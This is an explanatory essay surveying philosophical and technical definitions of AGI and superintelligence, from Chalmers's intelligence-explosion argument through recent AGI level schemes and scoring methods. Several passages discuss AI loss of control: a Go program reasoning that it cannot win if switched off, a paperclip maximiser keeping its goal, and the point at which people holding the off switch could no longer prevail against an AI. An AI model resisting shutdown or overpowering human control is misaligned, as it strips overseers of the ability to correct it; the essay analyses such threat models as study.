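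A government that wanted to prevent this would have to reach the galaxies first. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would spread through most of the reachable universe and wait there in case anyone arrived without permission. Every galaxy would then have an owner, but the universe could contain no new people, and the starlight that Bostrom describes as wasted would still go unused.

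Whoever went first would also have unusual control over the result. In older models of space settlement, colonies spread in short hops, and each generation could drift further from the values of the last. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, probes fly straight to their targets, so as few as two steps separate the original culture from its most distant colony. This makes it easier to carry out the original plan unchanged at all four billion targets, whether the plan is good or bad.

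Even a peaceful and generous settlement might leave people with little to do. Bostrom addresses this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which Genewein and colleagues include among recent works that discuss an AI utopia in detail. He asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that people now do for themselves. People without paid work could still play sport, pursue hobbies and raise children. But sufficiently advanced technology could offer shortcuts for many of these too, such as a pill with all the benefits of exercise. One of Bostrom's answers is that people could choose goals that count only if they reach them by their own effort, as they already do when they play games.

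More galaxies would not solve this problem. Someone who dreams of being a pioneer would find that a 30-gram machine had arrived first and built everything. People could agree to leave some planets untouched and travel there slowly, in ships they had built themselves, but they would know that a probe could have done it faster.

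## From 2010: is superintelligence a threshold or a matter of degree?

Legg and Hutter's scale has no line at which superintelligence begins, yet people usually talk about superintelligence as something that will arrive. Genewein and colleagues do both. They describe machine intelligence as a continuum, but they want a superintelligence to be "a clear step change" above the typical person of today. The two statements are compatible, because "threshold" can mean at least four things:

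- A cut-off that someone chooses on a continuous scale. Many countries make people adults at 18, although very little about a person changes on that birthday.
- A jump in the rate of progress. Machines might improve slowly for decades and then improve enormously within a year.
- A difference in kind between minds. Vinge's dog cannot form the idea of a prime number, however fast it thinks.
- A change in effects. A river can rise one centimetre at a time and flood a town only when it passes the top of the levee. For AI, the comparable points would be where people can no longer add anything to a machine's work, or can no longer prevail against it.

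Any of these thresholds could occur without the others. Machines could improve steadily until people had nothing left to add, or they could improve suddenly and then stall just above the human level. Much of the argument since 2010 has been between people who had different kinds of threshold in mind.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

In 2010 Chalmers rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a set of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

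1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again with that exception.
4. So, if no defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

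He gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it faster. He would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thinks the chance of it arriving before 2100 is more than half.

The second premise requires a method that people can extend. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the process to produce a genius. Brain emulation has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, because programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. He also thought it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit of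 possible intelligence with humans, as a critic could argue.

### How much depends on proportional gains

The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers and every later machine is 10% more intelligent than the machine that designed it. After 25 generations, the machines are about 10.8 times as intelligent as the original designers. The 49th generation is the first to exceed 100 times the original designers' intelligence, a level Chalmers gives as a possible standard for superintelligence.

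Chalmers also considers gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. As with the machines that never reach a score of 120, progress soon levels off, in this case at about 1.21 times the starting level. The cases in between are just as instructive:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Level after 25 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same (10% every time) | 10.8 times the start | None |
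| 2% smaller | 6.7 times | About 130 times |
| 10% smaller | 2.5 times | About 2.7 times |
| Half as large | 1.21 times | About 1.21 times |

If each gain is 2% smaller than the last, the machines eventually pass 100 times the starting level, but only after 144 generations. If each gain is 3% smaller, they level off at about 26 times that level. Nobody can measure the returns to intelligence precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

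Chalmers concedes that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. On Legg and Hutter's scale, for example, no score can exceed 1, so a machine that scored 0.02 could never become 100 times as intelligent. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but deciding which scales qualify takes a good deal of judgement.

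Chalmers gives only brief evidence for proportionality. He says Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, because people or machines might choose not to build a successor. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, since a foreign power might then succeed first. In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

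### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could differ in kind from a human one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes his answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2022, he said that general AI and humans "have the same range".

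A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, so no computer is more universal than another. Deutsch thinks explanation works the same way. In his view, people have a universality that chimpanzees lack, and there is no higher level to reach.

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, questioned whether people can expand the speed and memory of their brains as freely as this requires. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes an objection similar to Bostrom's point that following steps differs from making discoveries. He says that as a kindergartner he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would not have known why he was doing it, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

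Deutsch could answer that the child would grow up and understand. That is true of Boolean logic, but it doesn't show that adults can understand every explanation. People's success so far is weak evidence that they can, because if some explanations were beyond all humans, people probably wouldn't know of them.

Even if Deutsch is right, he rules out only a difference in kind. His argument sets no time limit on understanding. A theory that would take one person 10,000 years to learn is within human range, but nobody will live long enough to learn it. A machine with the same range could learn it in a week if it thought about half a million times as fast.

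### Many dimensions, many services

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so it makes little sense to call one mind simply smarter than another. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people.

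Kelly is right that a single number leaves out a lot. But a mind can still be ahead overall if it is ahead on every dimension that matters, just as an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best decathlete under any scoring system. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be ahead in every computable environment, but a superintelligence would have to lead only in nearly all the things people do. Kelly's objection does make it unlikely that there will be a single date on which machines cross the threshold. While a machine is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, whether it is ahead overall depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each one.

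Chalmers had prepared for this objection by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and others that people care about. The link can be loose: in one of his examples, a hundredfold improvement in the ability people care about takes a thousandfold improvement in the self-improving one. At 10% a generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if both abilities improved at the same rate. Even if better programmers were not better scientists, they might be able to build better scientists. Chalmers accepts that whether such links exist is an open question, and that they look more plausible for scientific ability than for wisdom or happiness.

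François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued more broadly in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence always depends on a body and a setting. A human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea, he suggested, would probably not survive for long. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from outside the brain, through language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much. Chollet added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it progresses at a roughly steady rate despite a huge growth in the number of scientists.

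If so much human ability comes from culture, machines can draw on that culture too. Genewein and colleagues describe a form of self-improvement resembling cultural evolution, in which AI systems produce proofs, software tools and written reasoning that later systems learn from. AlphaZero mastered its board games with a fixed design, by repeatedly training on the improved play it found through search. But a game gives instant, perfect feedback, which an office or a laboratory does not. Chollet's observation about steady scientific progress is harder to answer, and it became central to later criticism.

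*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) notes that Chollet still proposed, in 2019, to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge and experience. Intelligence measured this way is also a matter of degree.

The engineer Eric Drexler accepted that machines would far surpass people but doubted that they would do so as a single mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. One might design drugs, another write software, and others develop new AI services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do for its owners, without any of them having long-term plans of its own. In this account, superintelligence would arrive gradually as services improve one by one, although progress could speed up as they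 take over more of AI research.

Chalmers had considered AI without goals of its own and thought it might be a useful first step. He doubted that AI would stay that way, because somebody would eventually build machines with the full range of human abilities, if only by copying a brain. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the services might combine. A fully automated corporation, for instance, could pursue aims that none of its component systems has. Drexler's proposal is still a good reason to distinguish great ability from a single great mind. It matters less for the change in effects, since a network of services that did all research better than people would leave human researchers with as little to do as a single mind would.

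### Solving a problem and choosing one

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argue that common warnings about superintelligence rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. General intelligence, as they describe it, also includes the ability to decide what the problem is. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

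Müller and Cannon criticise an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. They think the first is true of general intelligence and the second of instrumental intelligence, so the two premises cannot be combined to support a conclusion. A program that considers only moves on a Go board is no threat to anyone. To become a threat, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But a machine able to think that broadly should also be able to ask whether winning at Go is worth killing people for.

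If this is right, machines that optimise might differ in kind from minds that reflect. But Müller and Cannon say there may be a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence, through some widening of the problem, to unlimited reflection on goals.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that reflection need not change a machine's goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more of them, so it keeps the goal. There are exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup>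 paperclips if it does. The machine would then agree, because changing its goal would result in more paperclips.

Häggström concludes that all intelligence can count as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample. He leaves some questions open in case objective moral truths exist and could motivate a machine. His reply shows that a machine could think about ethics better than any philosopher and still not act on its conclusions. It doesn't show that real machines will have a single, fixed goal. Many people have no such goal, and he doubts that people have final goals at all.

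Loss of control requires enough skill in enough settings, which is a matter of degree, rather than a new kind of mind. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental AI, badly designed or badly used, could cause very great damage without being superintelligent in their general sense.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad took up the premise that Chalmers's commentators had neglected. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good reason to expect sustained, accelerating growth far beyond it. Because the prediction is so unusual, he puts the burden of proof on those who make it. In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.

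Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad says the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove it.

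A single slow step can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers made nine-tenths of the process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, it would run only ten times as fast. Chip factories, mines and power stations are likely to be such slow steps. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply a player's expected odds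 against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already admitted this problem of scale, which can make the same record look like slow or explosive growth.

Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is more damaging. One case from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries still lay ahead, is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of AI. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example does not establish the link between intelligence and design ability that Chalmers needs. To show how badly projections can fail, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extended the world's accelerating population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas growth actually slowed.

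### Can more researchers outrun harder research?

The record of computer chips supports both sides. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, but chips kept improving because companies put far more people and money into the work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient programs, is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase in artificial researchers would take a little over a year at the same cost per researcher, whereas training 18 times as many human engineers took decades. This comparison leaves out the time artificial researchers would still need to run experiments and wait for new hardware.

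The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the possibility of a jump in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they offer a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. Models of this type depend on a number called *r*, roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles once. If AI does the research, each doubling takes less time than the one before when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction grows if each split atom causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer.

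The evidence does not settle whether the number is above or below 1. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader and one of its authors agreed that the 90% range for one estimate should run from 0.82 to 2.42. The reader also doubted that doubling the computing power would be equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. The author asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the first few copies would add more than the last few million.

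Another limit is the time it takes to develop each generation of AI. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten that time. If each generation doubled the ability of the last, with the first taking a year, the next six months and the next three, and the intervals kept halving, ability would become infinite after two years. If no generation could take less than three months, the first three would take 21 months, and ability would then double every three months. A thousandfold increase would take about three and a half years, which is still extremely fast, but ability would always remain finite.

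*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion on the philosophical criticism. According to the paper, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI abilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Better equipment or better thinking?

A newer objection is that machines will far outperform people without being more intelligent, because their advantage will come from better equipment. On this view, a machine with more memory, faster processors and millions of copies beats a person for the same reason that an accountant with a spreadsheet beats one with a paper ledger, though the spreadsheet doesn't change how the accountant thinks.

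Whether this is an objection depends on how superintelligence is defined. Chalmers explicitly refused to count greater speed as greater intelligence, so under his definition a very fast human-level machine would not be superintelligent. Bostrom, however, counted speed as one of three forms of superintelligence. Equipment is also hard to separate from thinking inside a brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and if size counts as equipment, better equipment probably accounts for some of what looks like a difference in kind between the two species. Genewein and colleagues imagine billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than people do, and find it hard to deny that this would be a step change from AGI to superintelligence.

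They also describe a more specific version of the worry, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from human writing, so they get concepts such as force and causality ready-made. They may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. If so, their superhuman abilities could come entirely from speed and memory, and each system might level off near the human level, although large groups of them could still go much further.

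To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the same amount of text, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity. That sounds right, but no single person before Newton could have done so either. Humanity needed many people and centuries of experiments, so a fair test would give a large group of models instruments and a long time to use them.

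AI systems have already produced knowledge that people didn't have. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is evidence against a low limit on AI reasoning, but weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts, because people had already posed the question in terms they had invented. A better test would be whether a machine could introduce an idea as useful as energy or natural selection before anyone had thought to ask for it.

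### The thresholds that survive

None of these criticisms rules out a cut-off, because a cut-off is only a line that someone has drawn. Whether it is in a useful place depends on what the line is for.

A jump in progress is possible but unproven, and it should not be part of the definition. A machine that took two centuries of gradual work to build would be as intelligent as an identical one that appeared overnight. A difference in kind is less certain. Deutsch has not ruled it out, but there is no agreed way to recognise one above the human level. If a machine produced a theory that no person could follow, the reason might be a limit on human understanding that more time would not overcome, or only the theory's length.

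The case for a change in effects is the strongest, because small improvements can have sudden consequences. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a machine that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% a step, it succeeds in about 60%. This modest improvement in each step would turn a useless machine into a useful one for an employer. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent leaps in AI ability may likewise come from the way researchers score the tests.

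They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition based on such an effect, under which a machine is superintelligent when it does virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. This test compares two measurable results, so no one has to specify how far ahead of people the machine must be. They decided against it, partly because it might be much harder to meet than their own definition. People who use AI to extend their abilities could remain useful long after the machine had surpassed tens of thousands of unaided experts. They also warn against reading too much into the name, since people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

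Different fields would reach this threshold at different times. People may have nothing left to add to mathematical proofs years before that is true of nursing or diplomacy. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be more accurate to expect a series of large changes than a single step when human-level AI arrives.

The point at which people could no longer win against an AI is harder to locate, because it depends on more than intelligence. A grandmaster who would lose to Stockfish in a normal game can beat it with an extra queen. At the start of any conflict with an AI, people would control the power stations, the factories and the off switch, so the AI might have to be far more capable than they are to win. If people had already put it in charge of those things, a much smaller lead could be enough.

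## From 2018: where general AI ends and superintelligence begins

Writers since 2018 have disagreed about how capable an AGI is and how much more capable a superintelligence must be. Their definitions differ so much that the same system would count as an AGI under some and a superintelligence under others.

### Outperforming people at most paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". When it came out in April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took this to mean that the company wanted machines smarter than people. The wording supports that reading, because a machine that only matched people at every job would not qualify. But because the definition says "most", a machine that outperformed people at 51% of the work and was useless at the rest would be an AGI.

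*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the "humans" in such definitions could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of everyone. An average adult cannot draft a contract or wire a house, so a machine could beat that standard and still be worse than every lawyer and electrician. If "humans" means the best person in each line of work, OpenAI's AGI is close to the superintelligence that Müller and Bostrom described in their poll, which differs mainly in that it must "greatly" surpass every human in most professions.

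It is also unclear how to count the work. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who each earn $40,000 a year and 40 surgeons who each earn $200,000. A machine that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons can do 60% of the jobs but only 23% of the work by pay. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to count by pay. AI meets his threshold for "transformative AI" when it can get hired, without revealing that it is AI, for half of all jobs weighted by pay.

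*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", raises other problems. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, although they may help someone succeed as a chief executive. The law or public opinion might also keep a machine from doing valuable work it is capable of, so its economic value would understate its ability. Much valuable work is also physical, but OpenAI shut its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to Morris and colleagues that it did not have physical work in mind.

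heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 as shifting emphasis from a future AGI towards the present.

### Percentiles for AGI and superintelligence

Morris and colleagues wanted a series of levels instead of a single threshold, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. They sort systems by performance and generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

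| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
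| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent (level 2) AGI would write Welsh better than half of the people fluent in Welsh, for example. Nobody is skilled at everything, so a machine at level 2 across all subjects would be far more versatile than any one person. Morris and colleagues think level 2 best fits most existing definitions of AGI, but they put OpenAI's definition at level 4.

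In this scheme, an AGI can reach the 99th percentile of human skill, but a superintelligence must outperform everyone alive. If a million people have a skill, a machine at the 99th percentile may still lose to ten thousand of them. The scheme does not require the large lead that Good and Bostrom asked for. A chess program that narrowly beat Magnus Carlsen would share level 5 with Stockfish, which would beat him almost every time. Morris and colleagues say their placements are rough. They place Deep Blue at level 4, for example, although it beat the reigning world champion.

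A level 5 system might also do things that people cannot do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or talking with animals. A system with any success at these tasks would outperform every human, so Morris and colleagues expect superintelligence to cover a wider range of tasks as well as perform better.

It would be hard to check that a machine beats everyone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that shares three authors with the levels paper, proposes testing machines and a representative sample of adults on the same tasks. The adults would have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and the tasks would cover ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. A machine at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Requiring it to beat the sample's best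 member would be somewhat stricter, but a single top score is too uncertain to make a good standard. About one person in a thousand, or five million among five billion adults, would also still do better than the best member of a random sample of 1,000.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality. The fourth is the ability to work successfully in most human cognitive domains.

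Morris and colleagues recognise that a general system would be uneven. They rate it by the minimum level it reaches on "most" tasks, and it may do much better on the rest. The share of tasks that counts as "most" matters more than any of the percentiles, but they leave it unspecified, guessing only that it is very high and probably below 100%.

### When AGI already matches the best experts

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* puts the line much higher. It divides AI that can handle many kinds of task into grades. "Human-competitive" AI performs at the level of an average human and counts as a weak form of AGI. "Expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy, and counts as a partial AGI. A "full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help.

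Aguirre acknowledges that this is a very high standard. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* of Keep the Future Human, he asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. At a research hospital, a full AGI could read every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, run clinical trials and schedule the staff, all at least as well as the hospital's best specialists. No human has this kind of intelligence, though a large group of top experts would have it if their abilities could be merged.

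Superintelligence starts beyond that point, where a machine outperforms humanity's collective expertise. Aguirre suggests picturing, at minimum, many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. He compares dealing with them to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

A machine slightly better than the best specialist in every subject would therefore be an AGI to Aguirre and a superintelligence to Morris and colleagues. Aguirre chose his grades because he thinks they mark the points where AI's effects on society change. He also argues against relying on a single "human level", because people differ enormously in their ability to do any kind of work, and because a machine that matches them in one ability will be far ahead or far behind in others.

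### A score that stops at 100%

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure that unevenness. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrowed a theory that psychologists built from more than a century of data on which mental abilities tend to correlate. The theory underlies most modern intelligence tests. The paper takes ten broad abilities from it and gives each 10% of the total score.

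| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list of numbers | 2% | 4% |
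| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has several parts. In long-term memory retrieval, fluency counts for 6% and not making things up counts for 4%. One test question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. Both models scored 4% for fluency and 0% for not making things up. People can grade the tests by hand, using the best questions available, so two graders may reach different totals.

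Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a strong ability can hide a weak one. A model that cannot store new memories may seem to remember a project because its users paste all of it into every conversation. They think this becomes expensive and fails on work that takes weeks. The total score can hide the same weakness, because a machine could score 90% while storing no memories, which is a form of amnesia.

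The score cannot show where superintelligence begins, because 100% is the maximum and marks AGI. GPT-5 already gets the full 10% for mathematics, and a machine that surpassed every mathematician in history would get no more. For superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Bostrom's 2014 definition. They also define "recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without people, and "replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They don't assume these types will arrive in a fixed order, and say some important kinds of AI may come before AGI.

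Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the ten scores because excellent mathematics can then compensate for a lack of memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10, the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

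Fourati considers both extremes misleading, so he averages over methods ranging from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. He notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support, since there is little reason to expect percentages on different tests to match. His argument about missing abilities is much better, because a person who forgets every conversation by the next morning cannot manage a company, even if they are very good at calculus.

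*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the ten-ability definition to claims that AGI has already arrived. It concludes that the models in the 2025 study do not qualify, because the definition requires them to match an educated adult in all ten abilities. It also finds that the definition does not specify whether a machine may rely on a person to prompt it, so a machine could have all ten abilities and still do nothing until asked.

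### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), set the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence further apart than Morris and colleagues do. They define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Morris and colleagues' level 2, although level 2 compares machines with people who have the relevant skill. The median adult cannot program, so a machine that wrote one working program would beat the median adult but still fall far below the median programmer.

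Their superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They chose groups partly to avoid deciding whether millions of cooperating copies of a program count as one mind or many. The group is the best that people could hypothetically assemble, so it may leave a task to its most talented member. This matters in fields where committees do badly, such as writing novels, because a machine that wrote better than a committee but worse than Proust would not qualify.

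Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010. That is about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. Aguirre's picture of superintelligence leads to a similar standard. In one year, 2,000 AGIs running at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 20,000 experts do in ten.

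Nobody can run this test directly, because it would take ten years and the experts would have to forget everything learned since 2010. The test is also easier to pass on tasks that newer tools have transformed, because the 2010 cutoff limits the experts' tools but not the machine's. With AlphaFold, one biologist could already beat the experts of 2010 at predicting protein shapes. The cutoff gives the machine little advantage on problems where tools have barely changed, such as negotiating a peace treaty.

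The date is there because better tools keep raising human performance, which also complicates definitions of AGI. A machine that translates far better than an unaided person may do no better than a person with translation software. Burnell and colleagues would give the people and the machine the same access to tools. Morris and colleagues think the right comparison may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

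Genewein and colleagues rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which people can add virtually nothing to a superintelligence's results. This definition needs no fixed date, because the people may use any tools they have. But it can rank machines in a strange order. Suppose two machines, each working alone, outperform the people. The first scores 100 and cannot use advice, so the people add nothing. The second scores 200, and good suggestions raise its score to 220. Only the first would be a superintelligence, although the second scores twice as high by itself.

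### A statistical test against expert teams

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) aimed to define levels that an auditor could check. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use. It runs from AAI-0, a fixed script that fails when a web page changes, to AAI-5, superintelligence. AAI-4, or full AGI, requires a machine to match human professionals in every family of tasks, plan well, coordinate teams and keep improving itself.

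For AAI-5, the machine must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks by a statistical margin:

*margin = (machine's average score − team's average score) / standard error*

The standard error measures how much the difference might vary by chance. It equals the spread of the differences across tasks, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests a margin of at least 2.

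Suppose a family has 100 tasks, the experts average 0.80, and the differences have a spread of 0.10. The standard error is 0.01, so a machine that averages 0.83 has a margin of 3 and passes, while one that averages 0.81 has a margin of 1 and fails. If the auditor uses 10,000 tasks instead, the standard error falls to 0.001, and the second machine passes with a margin of 10 even though it is no better than before.

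The test reliably shows that a lead is real, but not that it is large. It also has the tic-tac-toe problem. If the experts get full marks in even one family of tasks, no machine can beat them there, so no machine can reach AAI-5.

AAI-5 also requires the machine to produce work cheaply, keep adding useful tools, and keep its rate of self-improvement from slowing in at least 80% of the families. The last requirement mixes what a machine can do with how fast it is improving. A machine that had surpassed everyone and was close to the physical limits of computing might fail this condition because it had little left to gain.

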